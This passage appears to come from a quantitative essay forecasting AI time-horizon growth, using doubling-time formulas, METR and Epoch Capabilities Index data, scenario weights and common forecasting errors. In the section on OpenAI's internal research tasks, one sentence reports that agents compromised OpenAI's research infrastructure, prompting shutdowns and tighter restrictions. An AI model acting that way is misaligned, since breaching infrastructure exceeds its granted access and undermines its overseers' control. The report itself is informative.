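### Dates with one change of rate

A dated forecast needs a starting horizon, a current doubling time, a date for the switch and a fallback rate. If H is the starting horizon, D₁ the current doubling time, D₂ the fallback doubling time and s the number of months until the switch, then

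wait = D₂ × (log2(target/H) − s/D₁) + s

This applies to targets that lie beyond the switch. Leading models reach any earlier target after D₁ × log2(target/H) months, whatever the fallback rate.

METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview is a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours in April 2026. If the horizon starts there and doubles every four months until December 2027, it doubles five times in 20 months and reaches 512 hours. It passes 167 hours, the length of a month-long task, after 3.4 doublings, in May 2027. Reaching 2,000 hours, the length of a year-long task, takes almost two more doublings after December 2027. If the doubling time then switches to fourteen months, those doublings take about 27 months and end in March 2030.

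The table also shows the dates if the fast growth had already ended in April 2026.

| Doubling time after the switch | Month-long tasks, switch in December 2027 | Year-long tasks, switch in December 2027 | Month-long tasks, switch in April 2026 | Year-long tasks, switch in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (no change) | May 2027 | July 2028 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | May 2027 | January 2029 | March 2028 | April 2030 |
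| 8 months | May 2027 | March 2029 | July 2028 | November 2030 |
| 14 months | May 2027 | March 2030 | March 2030 | May 2034 |

For the year-long task, the date of the switch matters at least as much as the rate. Switching one month earlier delays the task by D₂/D₁ − 1 months, which is 0.75 months with a seven-month fallback and 2.5 months with a fourteen-month one. Switching 20 months earlier therefore delays it by 15 months in the first case and 50 in the second.

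Errors in the starting horizon grow in the same way. If the true horizon in April 2026 was 8 hours, the forecast needs one more doubling. The month-long task still arrives before the switch, so its date moves four months later. With a fourteen-month fallback, the date for the year-long task moves fourteen months later, to May 2031. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so an error of that size is possible.

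The switch to a compute-limited rate would be gradual in practice, which makes the eight- and fourteen-month dates slightly too late.

The two changes may also come at different times. Suppose the RL boost ends in December 2026 and compute slows a year later. The horizon doubles every four months until it reaches 64 hours, then every seven months until it reaches 210 hours in December 2027, and every fourteen months after that. Month-long tasks arrive in September 2027. Year-long tasks arrive in September 2031, 18 months later than in the table's fourteen-month row, which keeps the fast rate until the end of 2027.

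### Dates at 80 per cent reliability

The same calculation from an 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours gives later dates. Five doublings take the horizon to 99 hours in December 2027, so it reaches even the month-long task only after the switch.

| Doubling time after the switch | Month-long tasks, switch in December 2027 | Year-long tasks, switch in December 2027 | Month-long tasks, switch in April 2026 | Year-long tasks, switch in April 2026 |
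|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (no change) | March 2028 | May 2029 | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 7 months | May 2028 | June 2030 | August 2029 | September 2031 |
| 8 months | June 2028 | October 2030 | February 2030 | June 2032 |
| 14 months | October 2028 | December 2032 | December 2032 | February 2037 |

The stricter threshold adds 2.4 doublings. If the growth rate doesn't change, this delays both milestones by about ten months. If the doubling time rises to fourteen months from December 2027, the stricter threshold delays the year-long task by 33 months.

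These dates assume that the 80 per cent horizon has also doubled every four months. Kwa and colleagues found that the two horizons grew at almost the same rate in their original series, but this may no longer be true. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 80 per cent horizon grew quickly while developers scaled up RL and then, after OpenAI's o3, seemed to return to its earlier slope. The 50 per cent horizon did not slow as clearly. Another commenter reported that some METR staff suspected noise had inflated the 50 per cent horizons of recent models.

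If the 80 per cent horizon doubled every seven months from April 2026, it would reach month-long tasks in August 2029. Using the 50 per cent horizon's growth rate instead would give March 2028, which is 17 months too early.

METR calculates the 50 and 80 per cent horizons from the same fitted curve, which makes it hard to check whether they grow at different rates. As METR notes in its post on limits, better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80 per cent horizon, and this could explain some of the apparent slowdown. A forecaster should fit the 80 per cent series separately and compare its doubling time with that of the 50 per cent series. If the two differ by more than the curve-fitting problems can explain, the forecaster should use a separate rate for the 80 per cent forecast.

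### Combining scenarios

A forecaster who is unsure which condition will hold should calculate a date for each scenario and then weight the dates. The weights below are illustrative. All five scenarios start from 16 hours in April 2026 with a four-month doubling time.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Year-long tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds itself up | each doubling 10 per cent shorter | December 2027 | 25% |
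| Nothing ends | 4 months throughout | July 2028 | 20% |
| Compute slows in December 2027, other drivers last | 4, then 8 months | March 2029 | 20% |
| RL boost ends in December 2026, compute keeps growing | 4, then 7 months | October 2029 | 20% |
| RL boost ends in December 2026, compute slows a year later | 4, then 7, then 14 months | September 2031 | 15% |

With these weights, year-long tasks have a 25 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 45 per cent by the end of 2028 and 85 per cent by the end of 2029. The median is March 2029. Each scenario's date is uncertain, so a fuller forecast would replace it with a range before adding the weights.

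When two equally likely scenarios switch to their fallback rates at the same time, averaging their doubling times gives the midpoint of their forecast dates, because the wait is proportional to the doubling time. For example, suppose doubling times of four and fourteen months are equally likely from December 2027. These put the year-long task in July 2028 and March 2030, respectively. The average doubling time of nine months puts it in May 2029, midway between those dates.

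That agreement disappears if the forecaster averages doublings per year instead. The average is then 1.9 doublings a year, or one every 6.2 months, and the date becomes December 2028. Nothing about AI progress favours one average over the other. Neither average describes a future the forecaster expects, since both scenarios give dates at least five months from December 2028 and at least ten months from May 2029.

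The shortcut does worse at predicting the horizon on a given date. By December 2029, the four-month scenario reaches about 33,000 hours and the fourteen-month scenario about 1,700. A single nine-month doubling time gives 3,250 hours, which hides the chance of a horizon about ten times as long. A single doubling time also cannot represent scenarios that switch at different times, or a scenario in which growth accelerates and the doubling time keeps changing.

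In August, the AI Futures Project combined its three methods into a weighted mixture of complete forecasts, and each author chose the weights. Such mixtures tend to have a long late tail. The project explained to a reader that growth in compute and human labour slows later in the projection, which spreads the late outcomes over more years. The mean date is therefore often later than the median, so a forecaster should say which one a headline date represents.

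The group's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. Anyone who thinks governments or companies might deliberately slow it has to add that as another scenario with its own weight.

### Common errors

A slowdown affects only the doublings that come after it begins, but forecasters sometimes apply the fallback rate to every milestone from the day of the forecast. In the example above, applying a fourteen-month rate this way would move month-long tasks from May 2027 to March 2030, although models reach them before compute is expected to slow.

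Forecasters can also easily count one slowdown twice. The AI Futures model and the 2033 date from Whitfill and colleagues already include slower growth in compute and labour, so lengthening either forecast because compute will slow repeats the adjustment. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first projected dates by assuming that progress would continue at 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. They then adjusted for slower growth in training compute and labour, which the measured pace did not yet reflect. Once the measured pace reflects that slowdown, forecasters should drop the second step.

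The same mistake can happen with a speed-up. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, as Mowshowitz notes. That figure and METR's 1.9x describe much the same change, so multiplying them would count the change twice.

Mixing working hours with calendar hours can shift a date by more than a year. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, assumes a seven-month doubling time, and forecasts that models will manage a week's work in 2028, a month's work one year later and a full year's work by 2031. Those dates fit a week of 168 hours, a month of 730 and a year of 8,760. But METR measures tasks in working time, in which a week is about 40 hours, a month 167 and a year 2,000. In working hours, the same trend reaches week-long tasks in early 2027, month-long tasks in spring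 2028 and year-long tasks in mid-2030. Using calendar hours adds about 2.1 doublings to each target, which delays the date by 15 months at the seven-month rate and 30 months at the fourteen-month rate.

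## Testing slower rates against the evidence

Four kinds of evidence can inform how much weight to give each rate: the record of past forecasts, a second measure of capability, data on real work, and the history of other technologies. None of it yet covers a period when compute growth for AI slowed, so it tests the slower rates only indirectly.

### What the seven-month trend implied for 2026

When Kwa and colleagues published the time-horizon paper in March 2025, the strongest model in METR's series was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. The table projects growth from that model at two different doubling times and compares the results with METR's later measurements.

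| Model | Released | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate, with 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.8 hours | about 10 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 5.1 hours | 17 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40), counting cheating as failure |

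The seven-month forecast is too low in every case, by a factor of two to four. For the first three models, it falls below the lower end of METR's interval. Problems with the task suite do not explain the whole gap, since the lowest reanalysis of Opus 4.6, at 5 hours 20 minutes, is still 1.7 times the forecast. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gives the slower trend an advantage, because it puts month-long tasks in mid-2029, whereas the line that Kwa and colleagues fitted put them in 2030.

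In METR's post on the limits of the measure, one of the paper's main authors writes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after publication. A seven-month doubling time would have given 2.4x, whereas a sixfold rise implies a doubling about every three and a half months. The author still considered the long-run slope one of the paper's most important results and thought it was correct. That view is defensible for the years up to 2025, but the slope was a poor forecast for the following year.

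However, a fallback rate applies only once conditions change, and leading developers' compute was still growing about fourfold a year when METR took these measurements. The measurements are therefore evidence against using a seven-month doubling time for the near future, but they provide little evidence about the rate during a slowdown. They are stronger evidence against forecasts that growth would soon slow without any change in compute. The LessWrong author who proposed a return to seven months expected the slowing to start in 2026, and METR's measurements up to July show no clear sign of it.

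Forecasters who follow the field closely have also tended to guess too low for 2026. The METR staff member who forecast the year's best horizon soon raised the estimate more than fourfold, and the results in METR's report on Anthropic exceeded what both Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project expected. But *AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025, which ran at only about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The forecast should give faster growth more weight than these experts did, but their errors are too few and too mixed to justify a fixed correction.

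### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale that puts GPT-5 at 150. Unlike METR's time horizons, it does not depend on human task times.

On this index, Epoch AI finds that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The same analysis finds that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Both measures show a break in 2024, but its size differs between them.

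Growth has been steady since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the frontier's rise over that period at 14 points a year. In a simple check using Epoch's table of scores, the best score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Growth rates measured over shorter windows can be very different. The best score rose at 21 points a year between October 2025 and April 2026, but it hardly moved in the two months before and rose less than a point in the seven weeks after. A forecaster who looked only at those six months would have seen an acceleration that the longer series does not support.

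A rule of thumb turns these scores into doubling times. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports that among models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. So

doubling time in months = 12 × 5 / (ECI points per year)

Growth of 15 ECI points a year corresponds to time horizons doubling every four months, and 8 points a year to doubling every seven and a half months. These rates are close to METR's recent and long-run trends, respectively. Some agreement is expected because the conversion rule comes from METR's horizons, but the change of pace in 2024 comes from the ECI alone.

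Epoch AI also tracks the best models that do not reason at length before answering. They improved by 6 points a year, which corresponds to a ten-month doubling time. This is some evidence that growth without the reasoning boost would be slower than the seven-month trend. But developers moved their effort to reasoning models after 2024, so non-reasoning models probably improved less than they otherwise would have.

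### Anthropic's speed-up and the steady frontier

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, yet the public frontier kept advancing at its earlier pace. Both can be true because the frontier is the best score from any company. A company that speeds up while it is behind does not move the frontier until it takes the lead.

Epoch's scores fit this explanation closely. Anthropic had the best model in February 2024, fell behind OpenAI, and took the lead again in June 2026.

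| Period | Rise in Anthropic's best public model | Rise in the public frontier |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to August 2025 | 17.9 points (12.5 a year) | 23.5 points (16 a year) |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | 18.0 points (21 a year) | 12.5 points (15 a year) |
| Whole period | 36 points (16 a year) | 36 points (16 a year) |

Anthropic's public models improved 1.7 times as fast in the second period as in the first, which matches the estimate METR made before adding the newest internal models. Over the whole period, Anthropic's models improved at the same rate as the frontier. Naam attributes much of the company's acceleration to catching up, and METR warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

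Catching up doesn't fully explain why Anthropic moved faster than its rivals for ten months, and METR's later estimate includes unreleased models that these scores leave out. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, its progress should fall back towards 15 points a year once it has the lead. If it keeps gaining 21 points a year instead, the frontier will rise at that rate.

No company has yet publicly pulled ahead of the others. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google has come to the frontier since February. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. That is only about a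 sixth faster than Epoch's 14 points a year, although OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on AI agents. The evidence for a doubled pace therefore comes from only one company so far.

Progress differs between subjects. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. METR's tasks are mostly software, so the software score is the better guide to the time horizon. Epoch also recalculates the index as results come in, so comparisons should use scores from a single edition. Fable 5.1's overall score was 164 in Lee's analysis and 166 by late October, a change of more than a normal month's progress.

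### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmarks may overstate progress on ordinary work, because developers can train models on tasks like those in the benchmarks. OpenAI has published data that avoids this problem, because it covers tasks that the company's own researchers gave to coding agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI system to sort agents' tasks by how long a person would need and to judge whether the agent succeeded. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks, but over half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

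OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated that the rate of success without help rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

The logistic curve that METR uses can convert these percentages into approximate horizons. Let the middle of each range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, stand for all its tasks. In March, the odds of success were 0.23/0.77 = 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.13/0.87 = 0.15 on the longer ones. Doubling the length halved the odds, so the slope β was about 1. By October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, which gives a slope of 0.66. Solving for the horizons gives

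| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80 per cent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On this rough estimate, the 50 per cent horizon on real work grew somewhat more slowly than the recent benchmark trend but faster than the long-run trend. The 80 per cent horizon hardly grew, because agents improved proportionally more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

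The second result is much less certain. Both 80 per cent values are far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data, so a small change in the slope changes them a lot. OpenAI published whole percentages, and because of rounding alone, the true change could be anything from a fall of a quarter to more than a doubling. For the 50 per cent horizon, rounding leaves a doubling time of between about four and six months.

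Changes in the tasks could distort both results. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. Its September report found that they were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would lower success rates and hide some of the progress. But researchers also used agents more to monitor training runs and answer technical questions, which could raise the overall success rate because agents are unusually good at both. Agents succeed on 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 72 per cent of technical questions, but on only 35 per cent of attempts to launch training runs and 25 per cent of coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

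A shift towards easier tasks can raise the average success rate even if agents do not improve at any task. Suppose agents succeed on 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 35 per cent of all others. If monitoring grows from 10 to 30 per cent of the tasks, overall success rises from 39 to 48 per cent. OpenAI's data do not show which of the two shifts had the larger effect.

### Naam's case for slower progress on real work

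Naam's 16-minute estimate of the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguously described or impossible tasks and for failures in the agents' tools. He estimates nine minutes for Google from a similar chart that the company published with Gemini 4 Argon. The ECI rule of thumb implies horizons 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

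His claim that the gap is also widening matters more for the fallback rate. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

A constant gap would delay every milestone without changing the growth rate. Much of the 33-fold gap could reflect familiarity with the code. METR found a 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers, and accounting for that leaves a factor of about two to seven. Messier tasks and stricter standards could plausibly explain the rest. Shorter horizons can also grow as fast as longer ones. METR found very different horizon levels in other fields but similar exponential trends.

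Naam's evidence on the growth rate is thinner. Google published results for only one period, so they show no trend. The OpenAI comparison covers four months. Over that time, the recent trend implies one doubling and the long-run trend implies a little over half a doubling, a difference that is hard to detect when the mix of tasks is changing. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training on 20 July and restored it with tighter restrictions. From 7 August, researchers could run Astra only in higher-security environments. These measures may have limited agents' performance for reasons unrelated to their ability.

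His claim is still consistent with the flatter curve in the March-to-October data and with signs that METR's 80 per cent horizon has grown more slowly than its 50 per cent horizon. Someone forecasting reliable performance on real work should therefore give slower rates more weight than someone forecasting METR's 50 per cent horizon.

A fixed set of real tasks would give a cleaner growth rate. Epoch AI has begun to build one from its staff's regular work, including graphic design and research planning, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models that later topped the ECI also fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees. Progress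 on tasks with a clear score can be much faster. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its base difficulty.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons for such differences. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from older ones instead of comparing models with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Training for the test could make benchmark performance grow faster than performance on real work, but so far Epoch's results mostly show a lower level of performance. Repeated testing on the same tasks over a year or more would measure the growth rate.

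Agents may also contribute substantially even if they can complete only short tasks without help. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 30 per cent of the team's compute. These answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that agents can speed up research well before they can complete long tasks alone. Low success rates on long tasks are therefore weak evidence against the faster candidate growth rates.

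### How far past trends predict future ones

Other technologies offer a much longer record of exponential trends. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies whose costs tended to fall exponentially, each at its own rate. They modelled progress as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent, so after an unusually good year the forecast starts from the new level instead of returning to the old trend line. This agrees with the view that AI systems will keep the gains from a one-off boost even if growth slows afterwards.

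To test the method, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past dates using only the data available at each date, then compared them with what followed. In the simplest version, with m years of data and a forecast τ years ahead,

standard deviation of the error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, and it falls as the record gets longer.

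The formula also applies to the time horizon if y is measured in doublings. Suppose K is one doubling a year, which may be low given how unevenly the horizon grew in 2023 and 2024.

| Forecast distance | Error with seven years of data | Error with two years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 doublings | 1.2 doublings |
| 2 years | 1.6 doublings | 2.0 doublings |
| 4 years | 2.5 doublings | 3.5 doublings |
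| 7 years | 3.7 doublings | 5.6 doublings |

The length of the record hardly matters for a forecast one year ahead, but four years ahead, a typical error is a factor of about 6 with the longer series and 11 with the shorter one.

The standard error of the drift itself is K/√m. For a two-year series that doubles every four months, the drift is 3 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.7. Two standard errors below that is 1.6 doublings a year, or one every seven and a half months. Two years of fast growth therefore do not rule out a long-run doubling time of seven months. Farmer and Lafond also allow for correlation between shocks. If good years tend to follow good years, two fast years in a row are weaker evidence of fast long-run growth than two independent ones.

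In this model, the best estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last values. From GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon doubled 14.4 times, or once every 5.8 months. The lowest reanalysis of Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 6.3 months. A forecaster who knew nothing about the causes of the trend should therefore use a doubling time of about six months for a long forecast, a little shorter than the usual seven.

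The model assumes constant drift, but a compute slowdown could break that assumption. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, illustrates the problem. It held for decades despite many predictions that it would soon end, but chip makers hired many more researchers and built ever more expensive factories to keep it going. This is good evidence that an exponential can survive as progress gets harder, provided effort keeps rising.

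If AI R&D compute and research labour both grow more slowly, Moore's law gives no reason to expect the seven-month trend to continue. But chip makers kept raising their effort because each generation of chips paid for the next. AI developers may do the same, or AI systems may supply the extra research effort themselves. The history of technology supports a rate of about six months while inputs keep growing, but the rate during a slowdown has to be estimated from evidence on how capability depends on compute.

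### Observations that would change the weights

The ECI is the easiest measure to follow, since Epoch updates it with each major release. If each doubling adds five points, a four-month doubling time implies a gain of 15 points a year, seven months implies 8.6, eight months implies 7.5, and fourteen months implies 4.3. Each score has a 90 per cent interval of about three points in either direction. After six months, the scores projected from four-month and seven-month doubling times differ by only 3.2 points, so a forecaster needs about a year of scores to tell them apart. A doubling of the current rate to 30 points a year would be detectable sooner, because it would put the frontier 7.5 points above its current path after six months.

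To account for such an observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each scenario's weight by the chance of the observation under that scenario, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. We could apply it to the five illustrative scenarios for year-long tasks if the ECI again rises at about 15 points a year in the first half of 2027. We assume this result has a 60 per cent chance if the four-month doubling continues, and a 20 per cent chance if research is speeding itself up or the RL boost ended in December 2026.

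| Scenario | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds itself up | 25% | 14% |
| Nothing ends | 20% | 33% |
| Compute slows in December 2027, other drivers last | 20% | 33% |
| RL boost ends in December 2026, compute keeps growing | 20% | 11% |
| RL boost ends in December 2026, compute slows a year later | 15% | 8% |

The median date for year-long tasks stays at March 2029 because the observation lowers the weight of both the fastest and the slowest scenarios. The second and third scenarios gain weight equally because they are identical until December 2027. Capability scores from before then cannot distinguish them, so a forecaster has to rely on spending plans and chip orders.

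| Observation | Gives more weight to | Gives less weight to |
|---|---|---|
| The ECI frontier rises about 15 points in a year, after RL has reached a large share of training compute | 4 months | 7 and 14 months |
| The frontier rises 25 points or more in a year | under 4 months and shortening | every slower rate |
| The frontier rises 7 to 10 points in a year while compute still grows about fourfold | 7 months now, and 14 months once compute slows | 4 months; 8 months as the rate after a slowdown |
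| Several developers report a doubled pace, and their released models confirm it | under 4 months and shortening | 7 and 14 months |
| Anthropic stays level with its rivals and its gains fall back to about 15 points a year | 4 months, with the speed-up as catching up | under 4 months and shortening |
| Orders for chips and data centres fall well below plan | 8 and 14 months, from the date the missing capacity was due | 4 and 7 months after that date |
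| Capability growth holds up for more than a year after R&D compute slows | 4 months or less, even during a slowdown | 8 and 14 months |
| Success on a fixed set of real tasks grows more slowly than benchmark horizons for a year | 7 months or longer, for forecasts of real work | 4 months, for forecasts of real work |
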